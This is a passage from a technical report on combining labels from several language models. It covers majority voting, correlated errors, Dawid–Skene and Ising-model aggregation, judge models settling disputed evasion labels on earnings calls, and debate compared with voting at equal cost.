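The other datasets gave between 1.99 and 2.48 effective votes. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the result on MNLI. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the correlation between their errors rose to 0.456 and the vote's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

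The number of effective votes is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine a vote's accuracy. Chen proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the items, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. Every pairwise correlation is then zero, and the formula gives three effective votes. The majority is right on 75% of items if each item has either one wrong model or three, but on only 25% if each item has either no wrong model or two, assuming the four possible patterns in each case are equally common.

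### What the nine models missed together

On MNLI, all nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine models with the same accuracies but independent errors would all be right on about 29 items and all wrong on fewer than one.

Hard items produce shared errors even if the models have nothing else in common. Kohli allowed for this by estimating each model's error rates separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between the predicted and actual vote, and using ten levels explained 13.5%. However, human disagreement measures what people find hard. Shared errors on items that are easy for people but hard for every model still count as unexplained correlation, and they harm the vote just as much.

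The 51 joint failures seem to have had at least two causes. On 22 of them, no label had the support of half the human labellers, so the "correct" answer was doubtful. The models also shared a bias towards "contradiction", which they wrongly chose in 26 of the 51 cases, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

Kohli found that the vote was still more accurate when the models agreed. It was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine models gave the same label, and on 63.1% of the rest. But nine equally accurate models with independent errors would almost never all give the same wrong label, and these nine did so on 29 items. If people checked only the items where the models disagreed, all 29 errors would remain. On the 681 items with some disagreement, the vote was right on 430, and Qwen3-32B, the best single model, was right on 428.

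### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Voting did worse still on the 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law that Manrique and colleagues gave to 15 models in 2026. The vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and an oracle accuracy of 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also beat the vote, scoring between 85.6% and 86.9%.

The vote was still about ten points better than the average model, which scored 74.6%. Kohli notes that earlier research recommending panels of small models compared them with their average member, which a vote usually beats because it averages out the models' individual errors.

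Both weaknesses of voting were present here. The models differed widely in accuracy, with Command R lowest at 57.7%, and when they were wrong they usually chose the same wrong option. Shared mistakes must have caused most of the vote's errors, because fifteen independent voters with these accuracies would have given a correct majority on more than 98% of the questions, even with the weak models included.

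All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only five. Manrique and colleagues examined those five and found faults in both the questions and the models. One question asked about an official resolution that the prompt didn't include, one was ambiguous and one depended on a contested doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to prefer a concrete answer. A sixth question, which only one model got right, contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Adding voters can't fix a defective question, but questions that all or nearly all the models get wrong are worth checking for defects.

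### Why different models err alike

The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which analysed answers from two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if errors were random. On the second, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

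A regression then related each pair's rate of agreement on errors to what the two models had in common. On the larger leaderboard, pairs from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same architecture about 8 points more often. Shared training data and components are the obvious explanation. Models that look unrelated may share them too. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though neither company has described a connection.

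More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the regression controlled for developer. On the four-option leaderboard, sharing a developer added only 2 points to agreement, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed, compared with 60% for an average pair. The regression doesn't show why. One possibility is that accurate models no longer make careless mistakes, so the questions they still miss are mostly those, like the hardest Colombian questions, with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, which lead any competent reader to the same option.

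If this is right, choosing models from different companies offers only limited protection against shared errors. Kohli's results support this. Pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, hardly more than the average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven companies, the panel had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average group of seven. His full panel had only two same-company pairs, though, so the comparison between same-company and different-company pairs rests on little data.

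### Limits that more models cannot remove

Chen asked 67 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to solve 330 mathematics problems without multiple-choice options. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have scored more than 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

The results were different for multiple-choice questions. On 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models Chen could compare got each question right, so the limit was 100%, although the best model scored 84.6%. He then removed the options from 79 questions in the same test. Ten were now missed by every model, whereas none had been with the options in place.

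Labelling tasks also have few possible answers, so in a large panel some model will often be right by luck. But every model in a smaller panel can still be wrong on the same item, as Kohli's 51 items show.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived a limit on combining correlated models by any rule, including the best possible one. In their theory a model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and the score is part shared difficulty and part the model's own noise. If every model has accuracy α and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ, then the error rate of an unlimited number of models approaches

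Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their experiment on medical questions, the average correlation between hidden scores was 0.55. With that value and models that are each 80% accurate, the error rate never falls below 12.8%. A single model with 90% accuracy would beat any number of them.

The theory was a good match for the pattern of joint errors among Turkmen and colleagues' 12 models, but it may be too optimistic for larger panels. When Chen fitted a similar theory to his 67 models, it predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems. He observed 5.2%, and the underestimate grew with the number of models.

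### Small models that did better together

Qiu and colleagues found that combining their four small models could improve the labelling of texts about eating disorders. On 1,080 Reddit posts, all four together had a higher F1 score than any single model on almost every topic. F1 accounts for both missed passages and false alarms. On patients' accounts of weight stigma, combinations of three or four models also did better than each of their members. Pairs were less reliable because one poor model could worsen the result.

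The conditions were favourable, since the models were of similar size and some erred in opposite directions. Besides using votes, the method scored how well the phrases each model quoted matched the topic. It found the cut-off score that best reproduced the majority vote and dropped flagged texts that scored below it. A text that only one model flagged could therefore be kept if the quoted phrases matched the topic well, even though a majority vote would have dropped it.

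The patient accounts were also a somewhat easy test, because Qiu and colleagues kept only the 1,080 of 1,368 on which two experts agreed. GPT-4o, a much larger model outside the ensemble, was generally more accurate than the four small models on the Reddit posts. But patient records often can't leave a clinic's own computers, and in those cases the ensemble should be compared with the small models instead.

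Chen found another favourable case among six models with similar accuracies, from 74% to 86.5%. Combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average, and did better in all 60 random splits he tried. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for errors in repeated answers from the same model.

### Estimating each model's errors without an answer key

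A plain vote ignores what kind of mistakes each model makes. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for learning this from the labels alone. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator chooses each label when a given category is correct.

Suppose model A answers "contradiction" on 90% of true contradictions and 30% of neutral items, while model B does so on 60% of true contradictions and 5% of neutral items. A is then three times as likely to answer "contradiction" on a true contradiction as on a neutral item, and B is twelve times as likely. B's "contradiction" should therefore count for more, even though B misses more true contradictions. A single weight per model can't capture this, because A's answer is the stronger evidence when the label is "neutral".

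Nobody knows the correct categories at the start, so the method alternates between guessing them and estimating the matrices:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for every item.
2. Compare each model's labels with the provisional ones to estimate its confusion matrix, and count how common each category is.
3. For each item, compute the probability of every category. This is proportional to the category's frequency multiplied, for each model in turn, by the chance that the model would give the label it gave if that category were correct.
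4. Use these probabilities as the new provisional labels and repeat from step 2 until the results stop changing.

The method needs no labelled items if there are at least three annotators. With two annotators and two categories, there are four possible pairs of labels, whose shares give only three independent numbers. The method has to estimate five (two error rates for each annotator and the frequency of one category), so it needs outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

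Under suitable conditions, Dawid–Skene is much more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which annotators had different error rates for the two categories. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels and majority voting recovered 79.4%.

But step 3 multiplies the models' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the correct category is known. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that two well-known successors, MACE and GLAD, share this assumption, and that language models violate it. GLAD estimates each item's difficulty, but in its equations greater difficulty pushes answers towards random guessing, not towards one particular wrong answer.

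Suppose, as an extreme case, that nine models vote between two categories. Five are copies of one model with 70% accuracy, and the other four are independent models with 80% accuracy. The copies always win the vote, so they appear perfect in step 2. Each of the better models agrees with the provisional labels only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), so it appears poor. Step 3 then returns the copies' labels again, and the method settles at 70% accuracy.

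Dawid–Skene helped Kohli's models little, even though they were not copies. It scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the vote's 72.0%, and was within a tenth of a point of the vote on SNLI and RewardBench. On AlphaNLI it beat the vote by 0.8 points, but its 89.5% was still below the best model's 91.2%.

He also weighted each model's vote by its accuracy on labelled items, which changed almost nothing. On MNLI the weights were so similar that any five models outweighed any four, so weighting only broke the plain vote's 11 ties and gained 0.2 points. A third method, which used the measured correlations to set the weights, gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

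Kohli concludes from these results that the problem lies in the correlated labels and that no weighting can overcome it, which is too strong. Giving all the weight to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also a weighting, and it would have raised accuracy on SNLI from 77.7% to 84.2%. His experiments show that the weights he tried were poor and that the best model was hard to improve on.

### Modelling the dependence itself

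Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the assumption of independence. Their approach borrows the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets whose parts influence their neighbours. For two categories, with each vote Jⱼ written as 1 or 0, the log-odds that the correct label is 1 become

b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ.

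The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second runs over pairs of models and adjusts the total when both vote 1. If two models tend to call harmless comments toxic together, their bⱼₖ is negative, and their joint vote counts for less than two separate votes. In a simpler version, where the models' tendency to vote together doesn't depend on the correct category, the pair terms cancel out and leave a weighted vote whose weights already allow for the correlation.

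Dependence can even be useful. In one case that Balasubramanian and colleagues analyse, each judge is right exactly half the time, so any rule that treats the judges as independent gains no information from their votes. But the judges tend to agree with one another on items of one category and to split on items of the other. With enough judges, the amount of agreement alone is enough to identify the category almost perfectly.

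They tested the approach with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is the summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

These gains are much larger than those Kohli got from reweighting, and they required no labelled items. But the main comparison covers only rules for combining votes and leaves out the best single judge. This omission matters most for the summaries. About half of them were accurate, so a vote that scores 56.1% is close to chance, and one good judge might have beaten it easily.

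The method also has far more parameters to estimate. For ten judges and two categories, Dawid–Skene has 21 and the full Ising model has 111, which is why Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items. Unlabelled votes can look the same whether the judges agree on the truth or share an error, so the result depends on whether the assumed form of dependence is right. The researchers recommend checking the fitted model against a small labelled sample.

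Other recent methods look for a common cause instead of adjusting every pair. According to *JABER* (2026), CARE separates an item's real quality from factors that sway several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. *JABER* applies the idea to quality control, estimating both whether an existing label is correct and whether the judges share a lasting bias.

### What the methods cost in labelled items

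With enough labelled items, a program can learn which model to trust on which kind of text. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RAL2M*, trained such a program to decide whether a stored answer fits a customer's question, using the question's wording and the verdicts of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It was right 70.7% of the time. The best of the five models scored about 64% on its own, a majority vote 60.2%, and a debate judged by another model 59.7%. The debate accepted hardly any wrong answers only because it rejected nearly every answer.

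The program was trained on about 58,000 labelled questions to get that result. With 5,756 it scored 56.5%, worse than the vote, and it overtook the vote only when trained on between 30% and 50% of the full set. Some of the gain may have come from what the program learned about the questions themselves, without the five models. A version trained only on the questions' wording would have shown how much.

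Turkmen and colleagues used labels to choose which models to combine. Their method adds whichever model contributes the most new information to those already chosen, then looks up which answer was usually correct for each pattern of votes. On true-or-false medical questions, with about 6,700 labelled items, five models chosen this way were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 83.1% for GPT-5-chat, the best single model.

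| Method | What it has to learn | Labelled items |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | nothing | none |
| Dawid–Skene | a confusion matrix for each model | none with three or more models; 400 in the study with two |
| Ising model | each model's errors and the links between pairs | none, but 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items |
| Log-odds weights | each model's accuracy | a sample large enough to estimate it |
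| Best single model | which model is most accurate | a sample large enough to rank the leaders |
| Turkmen and colleagues' selection | which answer goes with each pattern of votes | about 6,700 |
| Hong and colleagues' program | which models to trust on which questions | more than 17,000 to beat a vote |

Finding the best model takes comparatively few questions. In the Colombian study, 305 were enough to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than each of the other 14 models by a statistically significant margin. They were not enough to rank the next three, but a wrong choice among those would have mattered little, since all three scored higher than the vote.

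## Evasive-answer labels: letting a judge model choose

Voting only counts labels, whereas a judge model can reread the item and may be able to tell a careless label from a sound one. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) used judge models to settle disagreements over how far company managers evade questions. Two of the three judges were the same models that had disagreed, so the decision often falls to the third, GPT-5.2.

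### Three labels for a manager's answer

The questions come from earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies discuss recent results and take questions from financial analysts. The *EvasionBench* project page illustrates the three labels with three answers to the question "What is the expected margin for Q4?" The answer "We expect it to be 32%" is direct. "We expect margins to improve relative to Q3" is intermediate, because it is relevant but leaves out the figure. "We are focused on driving long-term shareholder value" is fully evasive.

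Many real answers are harder to label. When an analyst asked about building plans in Berlin, a manager replied that the company couldn't say much, except that local cell production would serve the Berlin factory. Ma and colleagues label this answer intermediate, but a labeller who gave more weight to the refusal could call it fully evasive.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025, separately labelled each answer and gave a short reason. They disagreed on 3,645 items, or 16.1%. Ma and colleagues sent these items to three judges: the same two models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The judges saw the two labels in random order and voted on which was more accurate.

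### Who casts the deciding vote

With two labels and three judges, there are four ways for the two annotators to vote.

| Opus votes for | Gemini votes for | Winning label |
|---|---|---|
| its own label | its own label | GPT-5.2's choice |
| its own label | Opus's label | Opus's label |
| Gemini's label | its own label | Gemini's label |
| Gemini's label | Opus's label | GPT-5.2's choice |

If both annotators always vote for their first labels, their votes cancel out and GPT-5.2's vote decides every dispute. Let p be the chance that Opus votes for its own label and q the chance that Gemini does. If the two votes are independent, GPT-5.2's vote decides a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the disputes. This share is 82% when p and q are both 90%, and 52% when both are 60%.

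There is good evidence that models favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which appeared in random order without the models' names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight showed this bias. Answer quality can't explain the difference, because the models were ranking the same answer.

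Those were full written answers, which may have a recognisable style, whereas an *EvasionBench* judge could recognise its own answer only from a label and a reason of under 100 characters. But a model that rereads the same exchange may well choose the same label again, even if it doesn't prefer its own wording.

A judge that always picks its own label is an extreme case, though. In an earlier version of the study, Opus was the only judge, and it picked its own label in about 60% of disputes, even though that label always came first. Ma and colleagues took this split as a sign that self-preference was manageable, but the split alone can't show that, because nobody knows how often Opus's label was right. If it was right in 40% of the disputes, picking it in 60% would be a serious bias.

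On 1,000 answers labelled by a financial expert, GPT-5.2 was the least accurate of the three models, at 80.8%, compared with 84.1% for Opus and 84.6% for Gemini. It could still be a useful judge, because the two annotators, Opus and Gemini, are so closely matched that the threshold b/(b + c) is barely above one half. A judge that picks correctly somewhat more than half the time would therefore be more accurate than either annotator.

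### Disputed items are the hard ones

We can infer little from GPT-5.2's overall accuracy about how it would do on the disputes. Suppose Opus and Gemini also disagreed on 16.1% of the expert's items. To score 80.8% overall, GPT-5.2 would have to be right on 43% of the disputed items if it was right on 88% of the agreed ones, but on 59% if it was right on 85% of the agreed ones. A three-point difference on the agreed items therefore means a 16-point difference on the items a judge would have to settle.

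The two annotators are in a worse position to judge. At most one of two conflicting labels can be right, so their first labels on the disputed items are on average at most 50% accurate, however accurate both models are on other items. As judges, they can improve on this only by changing their labels in the right cases.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared models' labels with a person's in cases where the models disagreed. Six models judged whether a cited web page was relevant to a claim and whether it supported the claim. They disagreed on 378 of 1,248 decisions. On those 378, the models matched the person's label 38% to 85% of the time for relevance and 43% to 67% of the time for support.

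The best model on the full set was not always the best on the disputed items. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall F1 score for support, at 0.750. GPT-5.4-mini came sixth of eight overall, with 0.671, but led on the disputed items with 0.780. The overall gaps were within the margin of error, which is also a reason not to choose a judge by its overall score.

Some disputes have no clear answer for a judge to find. In *EvasionBench*, a second expert relabelled 100 of the first expert's items and agreed on 95.5% of the direct answers but only 74.3% of the intermediate ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that, in studies with fairly reliable human coders, two randomly chosen models disagreed roughly 8% of the time on texts that two people labelled alike and 25% of the time on texts that the two people labelled differently.

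### Judges have leanings of their own

Ma and colleagues found that their three judges differed in how often they favoured the direct, intermediate and fully evasive labels. A judge that always chose the more evasive of the two labels would be right exactly as often as the annotator that gave the more evasive label, so rereading the transcript would not improve its accuracy.

Strong models often lean toward certain labels. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had two models check claims from peer reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently more cautious than GPT-5-mini. It moved many claims from "supported" to "partially supported" or "not supported", and in another part of the data it moved confident labels to "not determined". As a judge, either model would probably have applied its own standard to the disputes.

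A model's leanings affect its labels more when the instructions are unclear. Leung and colleagues found that most disputes about relevance concerned pages on the right topic that contradicted the claim. The criterion didn't specify whether such pages counted as relevant, so each model applied its own reading. Adding a sentence to the instructions to clarify this might have settled more of these cases than adding another judge.

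Randomising the order of the labels protects against a different bias, a preference for whichever label comes first. In Ma and colleagues' analysis of this bias, Opus's label won between 63.5% and 68.6% of the time, which is high for a model that was no more accurate than its rival on the expert's items. If each annotator was right in half of the disputes, a judge that chose Opus's label 63.5% of the time must have been wrong in at least 13.5% of them, and at 68.6% in at least 18.6%. The disputed items may differ from the expert's sample, so Opus may have been right in more than half of them, but we can't determine this from the win rates.

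### What the comparison with people leaves out

Ma and colleagues report high agreement between the two human experts on those 100 items (Cohen's kappa of 0.835, which corrects for chance agreement). This supports the human labels, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels the judges chose, which Ma and colleagues never compared with human labels.

Their evidence for the judges is indirect. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the finished labels and tested it on the expert's 1,000 items. It scored 84.8%, compared with 81.0% when trained on labels the annotators agreed on and 80.6% when trained on Opus's labels alone. Its score was about equal to Gemini's 84.6%.

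But the gain may have come from training on more items, or harder ones, even if many of their labels were wrong. To test this, one could train another version on the same disputed items, with one of the two labels picked at random for each. If it also reached about 85%, the judges would have contributed little.

A direct test would take fewer than 500 extra calls, since about 160 of the expert's 1,000 items would go to the judges at the same rate of disagreement. The result could be compared with Gemini's 84.6%, the score of the strongest single model in the system. The test would also show how often GPT-5.2 cast the deciding vote and how often that vote was correct.

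### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested judges on choosing the best of several chatbot responses, a different task from labelling that raises the same problem. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Yet choosing the response with the highest score captured only 21.0% of the gain that always picking the best response would give over picking at random.

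Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts drew poor responses from every model, and GPT-5's judgements reflected this, but that doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Overall accuracy similarly makes a labelling judge look better than it is, because it includes all the items that any competent model labels correctly.

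Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two comparable responses to the same prompt got the same score about two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg showed it pairs of responses and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the share of the gain captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both shares were raised by the inclusion of 500 pairs with an obviously bad response among the 7,000 tested.

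When exactly one of two labels is right, a coin toss picks it 50% of the time and a perfect judge 100%. A judge that captures 21.1% of that gain picks correctly about 60.5% of the time, and one that captures 61.2% does so 80.6% of the time. In the invented example at the start of this report, where the stronger model scores 80%, the first judge would bring the system to 78.2% and the second to 84.2%. Whether the judge scores the labels separately or compares them could therefore decide whether using it beats relying on the stronger model alone.

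*EvasionBench* has its judges compare two labels side by side, which is the better format, though not in every case. With four responses and a fixed budget of tokens, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response once. Among pairs that had tied on scores, direct comparison was right 94.1% of the time when the responses differed greatly in quality and 66.3% when they were close. Disputed labels are more likely to resemble the close pairs.

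The choice of judge also mattered. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg found that GPT-5.2 captured 69.4% of the possible gain, compared with 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Combining the judge with the votes

A judge can be combined with a vote instead of replacing it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16,278 multiple-choice questions in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote many answers to each question, and the researchers drew pools of eight from them. In a separate call, the same model ranked the eight explanations from best to worst without seeing which option each one supported.

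The judge ranks the answers, each answer gets a weight based on its rank, and the option with the largest total wins. In one version with eight answers, the weights from first to last are the squares 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. If three answers give the correct option and five share a wrong one, a plain vote picks the wrong option. But if the judge ranks the correct answers first, second and fourth, the correct option wins by 64 + 49 + 25 = 138 to 66. If only two answers are correct and the judge ranks them first and fifth, the wrong option shared by the other six wins by 124 to 80, even though the judge ranked a correct answer first.

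| Rule for choosing from the pool | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 63.8% |
| Judge's top-ranked answer | 69.0% |
| Votes weighted by rank | 70.8% to 71.0% |

The judge helped mainly by choosing correct answers that were outnumbered by a common wrong answer. When more than 62.5% but not all of the model's answers to a question were correct, the judge's top choice was 3.2 points worse than voting. Where correct answers were rarest, the judge ranked them below wrong ones more often than chance would. It still beat voting on questions with few correct answers, because voting almost never selects an answer that rare.

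With pools of two answers, the judge's choice beat the vote by 13.5 points. This is the study's closest match to a setup with two annotators and a judge, but both answers came from one model. Each prompt also had the model consider a different option, which may have lowered the accuracy of the individual answers. The results favour the judge over a plain vote, but they don't establish that it beats the strongest single model, because Ji and colleagues don't compare the weighted vote with DeepSeek's normal single answer on the full set.

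Using such a rule in *EvasionBench* would require several labels from each annotator, because one label each leaves the votes tied. The reasons would probably have to be longer too. In 713 pools where wrong answers outnumbered correct ones, Ji and colleagues found that the judge did about equally well with only the answers or only the explanations, and slightly better with both. When they mismatched the answers and explanations, its ranking was no better than chance.

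Another way to limit a judge's mistakes is to restrict what it may overrule. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, gave a small judge, DeepSeek-R1-7B, full authority over answers from smaller models. The judge beat the majority vote by one percentage point on 500 arithmetic problems and by a third of a point on 300 questions about retrieved documents. On another 30 document questions, it scored 10 points below the vote, a difference of only three questions.

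Zhang and colleagues then replaced the majority's answer with the judge's only if the judge's appeared word for word in the documents and the majority's did not. If neither appeared, they could use a separately derived answer. This raised the share of exact matches on the 300 document questions from 15.3% for the majority vote to 17.3%. Some evasion labels allow a similar check. For example, a judge could be required to quote the figure the analyst requested before changing "intermediate" to "direct".

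### Clear, ambivalent or no reply

Politicians' answers present the same difficulty as managers'. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) was a competition to label replies in interviews with US presidents as "Clear Reply", "Ambivalent" or "Clear Non-Reply". A reply that only implies a position counts as ambivalent. For example, if an interviewer asks whether a politician supports a bill and the politician says they have always stood with working families, most listeners would infer support, but the correct label is "Ambivalent".

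In *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos (2026) combined xAI's Grok with Gemini 3 Flash. Each model labelled every reply several times, and a weighted vote merged the results. The competition scored systems on 237 replies by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Grok alone | 0.826 |
| Weighted vote of Grok and Gemini | 0.812 |
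| Weighted vote with a correction rule | 0.851 |

The vote was again slightly worse than the best single model. Tzouvaras and colleagues also tried debate on 50 replies the models disagreed on. It corrected eight labels and made eight correct ones wrong. Their debate added agents without adding different models, so it provides little evidence about debate between different models.

The correction rule, which uses neither a judge nor an argument, worked better. Tzouvaras and colleagues noticed that Gemini writes longer responses when a reply is ambivalent than when it is clear, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations. If the lengths follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ambivalent reply gets a longer response than a randomly chosen clear one about 80% of the time.

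The rule treats a Gemini response as a sign of ambiguity if it is longer than the 25th percentile of Gemini's response lengths in the current batch. It corrects the vote using both this signal and how consistently Grok gives the same label when it repeats the task.

The published scores let us work out what changed. The vote had labelled 103 replies "Ambivalent", when 117 really were, and the rule raised the number to 124. The system got 14 more of the ambivalent replies right and six fewer of the clear ones, a net gain of eight out of 237. On the 308 development replies, it also got 20 more ambivalent replies right and 13 fewer of the others. The vote had chosen "Ambivalent" too rarely, and the rule corrected this with a signal that helped to show which labels to change.

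The system came third of 41 entries, and the winner scored 0.89. But the rule depends heavily on the choice of models. When Tzouvaras and colleagues rebuilt it entirely from open models, pairing Gemma 4 with Kimi K2.6 improved the score by less than 0.005. With all eight of the other open pairings they tried, the rule lowered the score on the 237 test replies, by up to 0.046.

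## Debate and voting compared at equal cost in 150 mixed teams

Three models that debate for three rounds produce nine answers. If the result is more accurate than one answer from one model, the improvement may come from the exchange or just from having more answers. An equal-cost comparison tests this by giving a vote as many answers as the debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran this comparison on mixed teams of small open models. Teams of three different models scored about one point lower when they debated than when they answered separately and voted.

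### Rounds, revision and a final vote

The studies in this section use a procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has no judge.

1. Each agent, which may be a different model or another copy of the same one, answers the question separately.
2. Each agent reads the others' latest answers and reasoning, then answers again.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, the agents' last answers go to a vote.

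A debate with n agents and r rounds takes n × r calls, counting the first answers as round one. The matching control is a vote over n × r independent answers. When all the answers come from one model, researchers call this self-consistency.

Even with the same number of calls, debate uses more tokens than voting because each agent has to reread what the others wrote. When Ferreira and colleagues tested copies of one model, debates and votes generated about the same amount of text. But debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, including the text the models read, and took 1.6 times as long.

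### Why an exchange may leave accuracy where it began

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from debaters exchanging answers. They treat a debater's belief as something like an urn of balls, from which it draws its answer at random. If the urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, the debater is right 60% of the time. It then reads the answers of all five debaters, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each.

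On average three of the five answers are right, so the urn ends up with six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. A particular debate can go either way. Four right answers would raise the share to 70%, and one would lower it to 40%, but the rises and falls cancel out on average. In general, an urn with S balls, a share p of them right, that receives N answers has an expected new share of

(Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p.

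A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Here the quantity is a debater's belief in the right answer, so its expected value stays the same however many rounds the debate lasts.

Voting does raise accuracy in this model. Five independent debaters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time, before they read each other's answers. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for essentially all of the gain in accuracy.

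This argument is incomplete because the theorem concerns each debater's own accuracy, while the system's output is the final vote. In the example, we can calculate the vote's accuracy directly. After one exchange, the majority is right 66.7% of the time, slightly less than before, because all five debaters have taken in the same first answers and an unlucky first round misleads them all. If the urns start with two right balls and three wrong ones, the exchange slightly raises the vote's accuracy, from 31.7% to 33.3%.

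The second case also shows the limits of voting. More votes help only on questions where the right answer is the most likely one. Where a model usually gives the same wrong answer, more samples make that error more certain. The proof that voting succeeds applies only with more than K/Δ² voters, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. For four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that threshold is 100 voters.

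### Seven benchmarks with five copies of one model

Choi and colleagues tested five copies each of two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks. They tried nine versions of debate, varying which copies read which answers and the number of rounds.

| Model | One agent | Best version of debate | Vote on five first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
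| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

These are averages over the seven benchmarks. The comparison was unequal in debate's favour, since debate used at least 15 answers per question and the vote used five.

Most of the vote's lead came from mathematics. On arithmetic, the Qwen vote scored 99%, while a two-round debate in which each model read all the others' responses scored 76%. On the five benchmarks where the models chose from listed options, the same form of debate beat the vote by 1.3 points with Qwen and lost to it by 1.4 with Llama. Wrong answers in arithmetic tend to scatter over many different numbers, so a few correct answers easily form the largest group. This is less likely with a short list of options, because more of the wrong answers are the same.

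The method used to extract answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0% when each agent had to put its final answer in a fixed format. With an older extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may have arisen because agents' answers were easier to extract in later rounds.

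### Identical debaters who only count

The theorem covers identical agents who all read one another's responses. More importantly, it assumes they count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If correct arguments persuade agents more often than faulty ones do, the agents' belief in the right answer should rise.

As evidence for the theory, Choi and colleagues show that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. But their series seems to start after the first exchange, because its first value for Qwen on arithmetic is 54%, although single Qwen agents averaged 81%. If so, accuracy fell sharply during that exchange and then levelled off. On formal logic, it kept falling, from 49% to 40% over five rounds.

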